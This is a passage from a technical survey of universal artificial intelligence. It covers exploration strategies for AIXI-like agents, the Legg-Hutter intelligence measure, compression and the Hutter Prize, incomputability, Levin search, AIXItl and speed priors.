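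With a finite class, the agent's optimistic expectations can fail only finitely often. Sunehag and Hutter prove asymptotic optimality for finite classes and for compact classes, which are infinite classes that finitely many environments can approximate to any given accuracy. The class of all computable environments is too large for this method. It always contains an environment that fits the history and gives the maximum reward after one more untested action, so the optimistic agent would keep trying such actions forever.

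A Thompson sampling agent explores by drawing one environment at random according to the posterior weights, following the optimal policy for it over one effective horizon, and then drawing again. With weights of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, each draw has a 40 percent chance of selecting A, which leads the agent to choose Try. The chance that it has still not tried after ten draws is 0.6^10, or 0.6 percent. A dogmatic prior also cannot indefinitely prevent this agent from exploring, because an environment with 1 percent of the weight still gets 1 percent of the draws.

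Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved in 2016 that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, including random ones. It is not strongly optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that if the agent can recover from its mistakes, the total reward it loses relative to the best policy grows more slowly than time.

### Exploring for information

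Knowledge-seeking agents ignore reward and choose the actions from which they expect to learn the most. In the version by Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), the information gained from an experience is the relative entropy between the weights of the environments after it and before it. In the safe-or-try example, one Try reveals whether the agent is in A or B. The expected gain is

0.4 · log₂(1/0.4) + 0.6 · log₂(1/0.6) = 0.97 bits.

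Safe yields 0 bits of information, so a knowledge-seeking agent chooses Try at once. It does not seek out noise, because flipping a coin it knows is fair would not change the weights. But it has no reason to guard against environment H, where Try ends all reward.

BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2014, combines this agent with AIXI. It normally maximizes expected reward, but when the expected information gain from exploring for one horizon exceeds a threshold, it explores for that long. Its total expected information gain cannot exceed the entropy of its prior, a measure of its initial uncertainty, and this limits how often it explores. With an entropy of 100 bits and a fixed threshold of 0.01 bits, BayesExp expects to explore at most 10,000 times, however long it runs. The threshold actually falls over time, but slowly enough that the fraction of time spent exploring approaches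 zero. BayesExp is weakly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as its horizon does not grow too fast. It is not strongly optimal because its value can drop each time it commits to a long exploration.

An agent that never commits may instead miss the reward because it stops exploring for several steps in a row. In the example with up and down, suppose the agent decides afresh at each step t whether to explore, with probability 1/t. The probability that it completes a run of three downs around step t is then about 1/t³. These probabilities have a finite sum, so such runs eventually stop.

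Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, solve this by tying the probability of exploring to what the agent still expects to learn. Their agent, Inq (for "inquisitive"), considers "expeditions" of every length m, each chosen to maximize expected information gain. They include expeditions that it could have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier. At each step, it takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

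min( 1/(m²(m+1)), η · expected information gain ),

where η is a constant. Otherwise it acts like AIXI. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It allows at most 1/2 for one-step expeditions, 1/6 for all two-step expeditions together and 1/12 for all three-step ones.

Inq never commits to finishing an expedition, so the possibility of a long one lowers Inq's value only slightly. But as long as an expedition is expected to yield at least a fixed amount of information, its probability does not shrink, and Inq will eventually complete it by chance. Cohen and colleagues make the prior's weights fall slightly faster than 2^(−K) so that its entropy is finite, which limits the total information Inq can expect to gain. Every expedition's expected gain therefore goes to zero, so the mixture's predictions become accurate over any fixed number of steps, for every course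 of action, including those Inq does not take. From then on, maximizing expected reward under the mixture is nearly optimal in the true environment, and Inq almost always does so.

The result is strong asymptotic optimality in all computable environments, including random ones. It requires a bounded horizon, which geometric discounting provides. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can achieve this, but have no proof.

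Cohen and colleagues also tested a simplified Inq on grids with one hidden dispenser, which paid out 75 percent of the time when the agent stood on it. On a 10-by-10 grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well. On a 20-by-20 grid, Thompson sampling did worse. They think this is because the agents planned only six steps ahead, so a Thompson sampler moved at random when it sampled a hypothesis that placed the dispenser farther away. Exploring such a grid well only requires visiting new cells, so the test provides little evidence about environments where learning takes a long and specific sequence of actions.

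### Replacing search with self-prediction

All these agents still have to find optimal policies, which for AIXI means searching a tree of possible futures. Self-AIXI, introduced by Catt and colleagues in 2023, avoids this search by predicting its own behavior. It models itself with a mixture of policies, in addition to its mixture of environments. For each possible action, it estimates the reward from taking that action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Because the choice improves on the predicted behavior, and the self-model then learns from the choice, the policy can get better over time.

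However, a wrong self-prediction can prevent the experience that would correct it. Suppose Self-AIXI has three steps left in the safe-or-try example and predicts that it will choose Safe in the last two, whatever happens. It then values Try at 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.6 and Safe at 1.8, so it chooses Safe. After a success it would actually choose Try again, which would make Try worth 1.92, but it never observes itself doing so. Kim and Lee report that the original proof of Self-AIXI's optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. Instead of making these assumptions, they have the agent act at random with a small fixed probability, and prove that its shortfall eventually stays below a small number ε that depends on that probability.

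Their own agent, AIQI, also uses no model of the environment. It predicts its return, the discounted sum of its next H rewards, directly from its history and the action it is considering. It does this with a Bayesian mixture of predictors, each of which assigns a probability to every possible value of the return, which is rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. With probability τ, AIQI picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected return.

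Delayed returns complicate the learning. At step 100, an agent with H = 12 does not yet know the return from step 99, which depends on rewards up to step 110. AIQI therefore keeps N separate mixtures, where N is at least H, and uses them in rotation. If N is also 12, the mixture used at step 100 last made a prediction at step 88. The return from step 88 covers the rewards from steps 88 to 99, all of which AIQI has seen.

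Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can achieve strong asymptotic ε-optimality for any ε above zero, meaning that, with probability 1, its shortfall from the optimal value is at most ε in the limit. Random exploration gives every short sequence of actions some probability, so the predictions become accurate for all of them. AIQI then nearly always picks the best next action, given how it will behave afterwards. The shortfall at one step is at most γ times the expected shortfall at the next step plus a small error, where γ is the discount factor. Applying this bound repeatedly shrinks the contribution of the distant future and leaves only the small errors.

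The settings that the proof requires are demanding. For an ε of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, they come to an exploration rate of at most 1 in 10,000, returns rounded to 1/10,000 or finer, an H of 917, and at least 1,307 separate mixtures. The theorem also assumes a grain of truth. Each mixture must give positive weight to the true distribution of AIQI's returns, which depends on AIQI's behavior and therefore on the mixtures themselves. (A later section describes reflective oracles, which make this possible.)

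AIQI can fail when it learns from someone else's behavior. Kim and Lee describe a task divided into episodes of H steps. Choosing action 1 at every step earns a reward of 1, starting with action 1 and then deviating earns 0, and starting with any other action earns a small fixed reward, say 0.3. Suppose AIQI watches a player who completes the sequence in only 15 percent of the episodes that start with action 1. AIQI learns that starting with action 1 earns 0.15 on average, so it starts with another action, even though it could complete the sequence itself. AIQI is therefore not self-optimizing. AIXI would learn the rules of the task from the same data and plan the full sequence.

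Kim and Lee compared a computable version of AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that plans by random search (described later). The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a three-card poker game and a 4-by-4 grid. AIQI earned more reward in all three for the same computing time, because it decides much faster. The comparison does not show that AIQI learns more from each step, since AIQI ran for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW for 10,000. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with far more computation. They also set N equal to H and left out the extra mixtures that the proof requires.

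### The danger of testing everything

An agent caught in an inescapable trap, as in environment H, has a shortfall of zero. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that "commits suicide" at the first step and receives no reward afterwards is asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter consider this problem unavoidable for learning in environments that allow permanent mistakes.

Asymptotic optimality can require an agent to enter traps. However much evidence suggests that an action is fatal, some computable environment fits the same evidence and rewards the next attempt. An agent that is optimal in all computable environments must therefore eventually try the action. Agents that explore at random take such risks even when they have nothing to learn. With the settings above and two actions, AIQI would choose a known fatal action about once in 20,000 steps.

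Cohen, Catt and Hutter turned this argument into a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). They show that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that the best achievable value in the true environment stays below the maximum, since an agent already earning the maximum would have no reason to look for something better. Given this result, they consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too high. So AIXI's lack of asymptotic optimality is not clearly a defect, although a bad prior can still make it stop exploring far too early.

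Their alternative, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person who knows the environment. Mentee hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from the mentor's actions, and otherwise maximizes expected reward under its own beliefs. Its performance is guaranteed to at least approach the mentor's. In a simple test environment with traps, Mentee did better than both the asymptotically optimal agents and its own mentor, a weak player. But Mentee depends on the mentor to test the actions that matter. In environment A, a mentor who always chooses Safe could leave Mentee earning 0.6 per step forever, and the guarantee would still hold.

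## Measuring intelligence by reward and by compression

Comparing agents as different as AIXI, Inq and Mentee requires a common scale. Researchers have drawn two from the theory, one that scores an agent by the reward it earns across all computable environments and another that scores a program by how much it can compress text.

### Reward across all environments

Ordinary intelligence tests work well for people, but Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that these tests are unsuitable for a monkey or a new learning algorithm. They therefore looked for what existing definitions of intelligence have in common. Most describe an individual that interacts with its surroundings, has goals, and can adapt to unfamiliar surroundings. Legg and Hutter condensed this into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

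Their longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), develops the formal version. Rewards stand in for goals, and the range of environments includes every computable one. The intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V_ν(π),

where the sum runs over the environments ν, weighted by program length as in AIXI's mixture, and V_ν(π) is the value of π in ν from the first step.

This sum is also the value of π in a universal mixture before the agent has seen any data. AIXI maximizes that value by definition, so it gets the highest score when the sum uses the same reference machine as AIXI.

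The safe-or-try example shows how the scoring works. Safe earns 0.6 per step, while Try earns 1 in environment A, earns 0 in B and ends all reward in H. The table gives the average reward per step over three steps, followed by the scores on two machines. The first machine gives A, B and H weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the second swaps the weights of A and H.

| Policy | A | B | H | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
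|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Try, then Safe after a failure | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.225 |

The second policy scores 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 0.4 = 0.6 on the first machine and wins by 0.075. On the second machine it loses badly, although the programs for A and H have changed in length by only two bits. The first result is provisional because the three environments have 7/8 of the total weight, and environments with the other 1/8 could reverse it.

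No policy can score exactly 0 or 1, because the sum includes one environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. The lowest achievable score is as hard to reach as the highest, because a policy that minimizes reward has to understand its environments as well as AIXI does.

The measure also doesn't reflect how an agent chooses its actions. Leike and Hutter note that a computable policy can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by memorizing AIXI's early actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 459 steps have 99 percent of the weight, so a table of AIXI's responses over those steps scores within 0.01 of AIXI. Even with only two possible percepts per step, the table would need about 10^138 entries.

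Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, which they say people generally consider rational. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. One can also accept the razor as a rule for forming beliefs but doubt that it should determine how a test is scored. With these weights, an agent that excels in a trillion complicated environments may score lower than one that excels in a few simple ones.

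### Rigging the agent or the test

The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy as long as the policy earns some reward, so AIXI's score on the measure can depend heavily on the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter take a computable policy that scores close to the minimum on one machine and build AIXI on a second machine whose prior enforces that policy. This AIXI then scores close to the minimum on the first machine, although it has the top score on the second.

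Changing the prior used in the test, while leaving AIXI alone, gives the same result. Suppose AIXI's first action is "left". A new universal prior can put 99.9 percent of its weight on an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after "left" and 1 forever after anything else. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can also score within any chosen margin of the maximum on a suitable machine. The dogmatic prior achieves this by penalizing every alternative, so doing nothing can score near the maximum without earning much reward.

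These priors are contrived, but even the two-bit change in the table reversed a ranking, so ordinary machines may also rank agents differently. A Legg–Hutter score therefore means little unless one also names the machine.

*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, treats machine intelligence as a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to universal AI at its endpoint. On a fixed universal machine, the endpoint is an upper bound because no system can score higher than AIXI. However, nobody knows AIXI's score or a human's on any universal machine, so the size of the gap between them is unknown. The endpoint would also be a different agent on a different machine.

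### Testing agents on random programs

Legg and Joel Veness turned the measure into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They used a variant of BF, a programming language with a few one-character instructions, as the reference machine. Their test generates random programs, lets the agent interact with each one for a fixed number of steps, and averages the rewards. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so there is no need to calculate the weights. The test discards programs that take too long to respond.

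Half of the test runs reverse the sign of the rewards, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero. An agent can beat that score only by learning which outcomes the current program rewards.

Legg and Veness compared a random agent, a simple agent that tracks the average reward of each action, several versions of Q-learning (a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state), and MC-AIXI-CTW, the approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI-CTW scored highest, followed by the Q-learning agents, the simple agent, and the random agent. Most researchers would have predicted this order, which suggests that the measure gives sensible results on at least one machine not designed to favor a particular agent.

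The test barely measures performance in complex environments. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a sample of 10,000 programs gives an average with a standard error of at most 0.005. But a particular 30-bit program appears only about once in a billion samples. An agent's score comes almost entirely from very short programs, most of which do nothing interesting.

### From prediction to compression

Compression is much easier to measure than reward, because measuring it requires only a file and a way to count bytes. Arithmetic coding links compression to Solomonoff induction by converting any predictor into a compressor.

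The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it according to the predictor's probabilities for the first bit. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual bit, divides that part in the same way for the second bit, and so on. Suppose that a predictor always gives a 1 a probability of 3/4, and the file is 1101. If 1 gets the lower part each time, the intervals are

- after 1: 0 to 3/4
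- after 11: 0 to 9/16
- after 110: 27/64 to 36/64
- after 1101: 108/256 to 135/256.

The coder now needs a string of bits that identifies a point in the last interval. All binary fractions that begin 0.0111 lie between 112/256 and 128/256, so it can send 0111. The decompressor runs the same predictor and divides the interval in the same way. It sees that 0111 falls in the part for 1, then in the part for 1 again, then 0, then 1. (It also needs to know where the file ends.)

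The width of the last interval is 3/4 · 3/4 · 1/4 · 3/4 = 27/256, which is the probability the predictor gave to the whole file. An interval of width P contains the whole range of some codeword of fewer than log₂(1/P) + 2 bits. Since log₂(1/P) is the predictor's total log loss, the compressed length is within two bits of the log loss. A four-bit file is too short to compress, but a file of 1,000 bits with 750 ones has a log loss of 811 bits under this predictor and shrinks to at most 813 bits.

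Large language models learn to predict text by minimizing the same loss. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, points out that their initial training therefore explicitly minimizes the number of bits they would need to encode text.

The universal prior would make an almost unbeatable compressor because of its log-loss bound, but no computer can run it. People who write compressors therefore look for computable predictors that do well on real data.

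### The Hutter Prize

Hutter launched a prize for compressing text in 2006. Its organizers argue in *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* that a program has to find regularities in data to compress it, and that a program that compressed an encyclopedia well enough would have to "understand" its contents.

Since 2020, the task has been to compress enwik9 without losing any information. *About the Test Data* (Mahoney, 2006) describes this file as the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia as of 3 March 2006.

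Under the Hutter Prize rules, an entry's size includes the program that restores the file as well as the compressed data. Without this rule, an entrant could put all of enwik9 inside the decompressor and claim to have compressed it to a single byte. The compressor's size counts too. An entry is usually a self-extracting archive, which is a program that outputs enwik9, so the archive's length is an upper bound on the file's Kolmogorov complexity, with a PC as the reference machine.

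Each program may use 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, but no graphics processor. The time limit is 70,000 hours divided by the computer's score on a standard speed test, or about 49 hours on one core of one of the committee's test machines. A new record must be at least 1 percent smaller than the old one, and it earns €500,000 multiplied by the fractional reduction in size.

As of October 2026, the record is 100,424,672 bytes, about a tenth of the original file, or 0.80 bits per byte of Wikipedia, including the software. Vladimir Ivanov set it on 24 July 2026 with fx2-cmix-T and won €37,300. The record before 2026 was 110,793,128 bytes, and three winning entries within a month cut it by more than 9 percent. *Semi-automated Judging Assistant* (Bowery, 2026), an August post by a member of the prize committee, mentions a 30-fold increase in the rate of entries.

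### Language models as compressors

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues used arithmetic coding with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind had trained mainly on text. This method compressed small patches of photographs to 43.4 percent of their original size, compared with 58.5 percent for the image format PNG. It compressed speech recordings to 16.4 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the audio format FLAC. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it adapted to the patterns in images and sound using the few thousand bytes it could process at once.

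These figures leave out the size of the model, so they measure compression for someone who already has it. At 2 bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 GB, 140 times the size of enwik9. Greene has since used the same approach with the newer Qwen3 models, also without counting their size.

The weights don't have to be stored if the decompressor can learn them again. Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, compressed enwik9 to 105,388,353 bytes with a network of 163 million parameters. It starts from a pre-trained model that occupies 4.33 MB and continues to learn as it works through the file. The decompressor repeats every learning step on the text it has already restored, so it always has the same weights as the compressor. At 2 bytes each, the final weights would take up 326 MB, about three times the size of the whole entry. This result ranked second in September on the *Large Text Compression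 Benchmark*, which uses the same file but offers no prize money.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues tested whether compression predicts other abilities. They evaluated about 30 public language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics, and measured how well each model compressed text from related fields. The average benchmark score fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of about −0.95.

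Their result concerns models that had only learned to predict text. Later training with rewards can improve a model's answers without improving its predictions of ordinary web pages, so the same linear relationship may not hold for models trained this way. A strong correlation also does not show that compression causes the other abilities, since larger models with more training data tend to do better at both.

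### Model size, memorization and goals

Which compressor wins depends largely on whether the model's size is counted as part of the compressed output. If it isn't, a model can do well simply by storing more text. Counting it makes the result depend on the amount of data. Suppose a 140 GB model compresses text to 8 percent of its size and a tiny program compresses it to 10 percent. The large model saves an extra 20 MB per gigabyte, so its total output is smaller only after 7,000 GB of text. The Hutter Prize counts the model's size and uses a one-gigabyte file, so it rules out large models, the kind of system that has made the most progress in AI, however well they predict.

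Memorization affects compression tests differently from reward tests. A language model may have seen the test text, or copies of it, during training, and Wikipedia is in nearly every training set. But memorization doesn't fully explain good compression. In early 2026, a compressor based on a small language model reduced a document published after the model's training data ended to only 0.72 bits per byte. That was one document, and some texts are easier to compress than others.

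The Hutter Prize counts every byte of an entry, including any part of the test file, enwik9, stored in the program. Entries can still exploit the file's peculiarities, and the rules allow a program to fail on every other input. *fx2-cmix*, the 2024 winner, reorders the Wikipedia articles and rewrites their formatting before compressing them. In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) suspects that recent entries are overfitted to enwik9 and asks whether they learn syntax and meaning or only formatting. By contrast, *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) evaluates general-purpose compressors.

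Log loss also weights every bit equally. Saving a thousand bits on punctuation improves the score as much as saving a thousand bits on an article's facts, although only the facts would help someone who had to act on them.

Finally, a compressor has no goals and takes no actions. The organizers of the Hutter Prize say that compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently. AIXI relies on a predictor, but it also has to choose which data to collect. An agent that always plays Safe in environment A could compress its record of rewards to almost nothing and still miss the higher reward from Try.

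## Incomputability and versions with bounded resources

The universal prior and AIXI are both incomputable, and no better definition could avoid this. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that any predictor that learns every computable sequence must be incomputable. Researchers have therefore asked how closely a real computer can approximate them, and which guarantees still hold when programs are limited in length and running time.

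### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) recounts that Putnam saw such a formula as the design for a "cleverest possible" learning machine. The machine would have to be computable, and on every computable sequence it would eventually have to give the correct next bit a probability above 1/2 and keep doing so.

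No computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence by calculating its probability of a 1 at each step, then adding a 0 if that probability is above 1/2 and a 1 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never gives more than 1/2 to the bit that arrives.

Suppose a predictor has seen n bits, k of them ones, and gives another 1 the probability (k+1)/(n+2), a rule that goes back to Laplace. Let the next bit be 1 whenever this probability is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The first five predictions are then 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and 1/2, and the sequence begins 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The bits keep alternating, but the predictor's probabilities never reflect this pattern. One could add a hypothesis about alternating bits, but the same procedure would then produce another sequence that the improved predictor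 predicts badly.

Carnap wanted to consider only laws under which each outcome depends on a fixed number of preceding outcomes, and a computable mixture can cover all of those. Putnam had argued that existing scientific methods could establish a law about what happens at prime-numbered positions, so an adequate formula should too. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously.

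Putnam also claimed that another method meets both conditions. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and the method predicts with the earliest proposal that fits all the data. If someone proposes the true hypothesis, the method eventually settles on it. Sterkenburg objects that Putnam is comparing a specific formula with a general scheme. Once someone fixes a computable rule for proposing hypotheses, the diagonal argument applies to the resulting method too.

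### M and its predictions

M learns every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable, but a program can still approximate M(x) from below. Levin's move from measures to semimeasures resembles the move from total functions, which give an answer for every input, to partial functions, which may not. If a program could list all total computable functions f₁, f₂, …, then the function f_i(i) + 1 would also be total and computable, yet differ from every function on the list. If the list also includes partial functions, f_i(i) may be undefined, and the contradiction disappears.

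Each prediction, however, is a ratio of two values of M, and no program can approximate these ratios from below. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) contains the first proof, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter one. If such a program existed, we could use it to build a sequence by adding ones until its lower bound for another 1 exceeds 1/2, then adding a 0 and repeating the process. The bound must eventually exceed 1/2 in each run because M learns any sequence that continues with ones forever. The resulting sequence is computable, so M should learn it too. But M gives each added 0 a probability below 1/2, so it never does, which is a contradiction.

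M's predictions are therefore only limit-computable, so a forecaster who has to stop at a finite time may be far from the correct value. Suppose the forecaster has by then found programs with a total weight of 0.010 that continue the data with a 0, and programs with a total weight of 0.002 that continue it with a 1. After rescaling, the probability of a 0 is 10/12, or 83 percent. With more time, the forecaster might have found that a slow program with a weight of 0.04 prints a 1, which would have lowered the probability of a 0 to 10/52, or 19 percent. Both lower bounds on M were correct throughout, but they did not limit the error in their ratio.

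Sterkenburg argues that someone who has to predict in every round needs a way to decide when to stop calculating. If a program can decide this, the procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can, it is misleading to say that the ideal is within reach of computers. Counting all limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods and looking for the best one does not help either. Putnam's construction also works for machines that can consult a solution to the halting problem, so the best predictor would again fall outside the class.

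### Why AIXI is harder to approximate

Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research. They first prove that AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. If it were, some environment could simulate it, give a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and give a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation. AIXI would receive no reward there, and as it learned this, its estimate of its own policy's value would approach 0. But the environment assigns probability 1 to every percept AIXI receives, so its weight never falls below its prior weight, say 2^(−1000), and the value of deviating is always at least 2^(−1000). Once AIXI's estimate for its own policy falls below that, it should deviate, which contradicts the assumption that its policy is optimal.

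Limit-computability fails for two further reasons. The first is that a program has to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. If it can calculate each value to any accuracy, it can treat the actions as tied until the calculation shows that they differ, and its choice will settle. If the values are only limit-computable, this method no longer works, because an apparent difference may vanish later.

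The second reason is Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite horizon, which counts only rewards in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends everything, while the other gives a tiny reward once and then nothing forever. The original definition favors the second action. It also requires the agent to determine which environments continue forever, and no ordinary program that keeps revising its guesses is sure to settle on the right answer.

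They solve both problems by changing the requirements. Their revised value adds up each reward as it arrives, whether or not the environment later stops. Since rewards are never negative, looking further ahead never lowers this sum, so the value is limit-computable. They also accept an ε-optimal policy, one whose value is always within ε of the best. The resulting agent is limit-computable on every reference machine. This sacrifices little value, because ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

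Under the original definition, even an ε-optimal AIXI is not limit-computable for some reference machines. The exact agent's status under the revised definition is less clear. Leike and Hutter prove that it is not computable, but that a machine with access to a solution to the halting problem could limit-compute it.

| Ideal | Level | What one has at a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of a computable list of computable measures | Computable | An answer of known accuracy, if there was enough time |
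| M(x) | Approximable from below | A reliable lower bound, at an unknown distance from M(x) |
| M's predictions; ε-optimal AIXI with the revised value | Limit-computable | A guess that more time may improve or worsen |
| AIXI with the original infinite-horizon value, on some machines | Above limit-computable | No method whose guesses are sure to settle |

The difficulty comes mainly from not knowing the environment. If the agent knows the environment, the environment is computable and never stops, and the discount function is computable, then an ε-optimal policy is computable. Exploration need not add to the difficulty. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a limit-computable agent, based on BayesExp, that is weakly asymptotically optimal.

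### Levin search and Kt

A limit-computable agent can still take longer than any deadline allows. To get guarantees about time, researchers have limited how long programs may run, and Levin devised the simplest method.

Levin search solves problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding two factors of a large number. We don't need to know which program will work, because the search runs all programs in parallel and checks every output. Each program of length ℓ bits gets a share 2^(−ℓ) of the time. Suppose a 10-bit program needs 1,000 steps to find the factors, including the check. It gets one step in every 1,024, so the search succeeds within 1,024,000 steps.

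The search can also proceed in phases. In phase i, it runs each program of length ℓ ≤ i for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, starting from the beginning each time. The 10-bit program gets 512 steps in phase 19, which is too few, and 1,024 in phase 20. If programs are self-delimiting, phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total, so the first 20 phases take at most about 2.1 million steps.

This search is as fast as any program that solves the problem, up to a factor that does not depend on the size of the problem. For a 100-bit program, that factor is 2^100, or about 10^30. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) shows how easily an analysis can omit such factors. In a cruder search, the first program on a list gets every second step, the second gets every second remaining step, and so on, so the thousandth program gets only about one step in 2^1000. But Levin's phased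 search is also on the list, so in theory the cruder search is slower than Levin's only by a constant factor.

Levin search also suggests a measure of complexity that counts time as well as length:

Kt(x) = the minimum, over programs p that print x, of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x),

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. One extra bit of length costs as much as a doubling of the running time. A 20-bit program that takes 2^40 steps has a cost of 60, and a 40-bit program that takes 2^10 steps has a cost of 50. If both print x, K favors the first and Kt the second. Unlike K, Kt is computable. A program that contains x word for word gives an upper limit on the cost, and only finitely many combinations of program and running time lie below that limit.

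### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Many problems do not suit Levin search because checking an answer can take about as long as calculating it, as may be the case for the product of two large matrices. Hutter's algorithm covers any problem that can be specified formally, by searching for proofs that a program is correct instead of testing its output.

The user supplies a specification p*, which can be a slow program for the same task, and an input x. Three processes then run in parallel.

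- Process A gets 10 percent of the time. It goes through all proofs in a formal system, looking for proofs that some program p always gives the same answer as p* and never takes longer than a time bound t_p. It puts each such program on a list.
- Process B gets another 10 percent. It calculates the listed time bounds for the input x and keeps track of the program with the lowest one. It divides its time as Levin search does, so that one slow calculation cannot block the others.
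- Process C gets 80 percent. It runs the current best program for 1 step, then the best one at that point for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, until a program finishes.

Hutter proves that for every program p for which the required proof exists, the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The factor of 5 arises because C may use up to four times t_p(x) steps, as it keeps starting over with a doubled budget, and it has only 80 percent of the time. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, a paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber, reports that Hutter later told him the factor could come arbitrarily close to 1.

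The standard way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and a known method needs a multiple of n^2.81. If a method exists that needs only a multiple of n² log n, and this is provable in principle, Hutter's algorithm already achieves that rate when given only the standard method. Some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. Hutter avoids this difficulty by comparing his algorithm only with programs that have proofs. The algorithm consists of the specification and a fixed piece of code, so he also concludes that the fastest provable program for a task is among the shortest.

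The constants make the result useless in practice. For a proof of L bits, c, the time allowed for finding the proof, is roughly 40 · 2^(L+1) steps, multiplied by a factor that grows with L². If L is 1,000, the equivalent of about 125 characters of plain text, c exceeds 10^300 steps. Until that time has passed, process C runs p* or whatever program an easier proof has supplied, so the algorithm would gain nothing from the faster method on matrices of any practical size. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* calls both Levin search and Hutter's algorithm academic exercises for this reason.

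### AIXItl

Hutter had already used proof search for agents. His original report on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, describes an agent, now called AIXItl, that uses a "best vote" among all programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action.

At each step, every admitted program outputs an action and a rating, which is its estimate of the value it will achieve from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest rating. Without a restriction on ratings, a program could get its action chosen every time by always outputting the maximum. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* therefore defines a program as valid if its rating never exceeds its true value under the universal mixture ξ. Before it starts to act, AIXItl checks all proofs up to a fixed length and admits only the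 programs proven valid.

At every step, AIXItl has a rating at least as high as that of any admitted program. No rating overstates a program's expected reward under ξ, so the chosen program's expected reward is at least its rating. AIXItl is computable and takes time of order t · 2^l per action.

With programs limited to 20 bits and 1,000 steps, each action takes about a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can handle. But 20 bits is not enough to store three characters of text. With limits of 100 bits and a million steps, each action takes about 10^36 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 40 billion years per action. The search for proofs takes additional time, which doubles with every bit of proof length.

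The requirement of a proof also weakens the guarantee. Any program can qualify by always rating itself at 0, since rewards are never negative, but it will then lose to any qualifying program with a positive rating. To win, a program needs a high rating and a proof that the rating is justified, so one that acts very well for reasons nobody can prove has no advantage over one that does nothing. Because the ratings refer to ξ, AIXItl also depends on the reference machine, as AIXI does.

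### Speed priors

AIXItl puts a fixed limit on running time. A speed prior instead gives slow programs less weight, without excluding any of them. Schmidhuber proposed the first one, S_Fast, in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, added a variant based on Kt. Compared with M, the weights are

- M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))
- S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)
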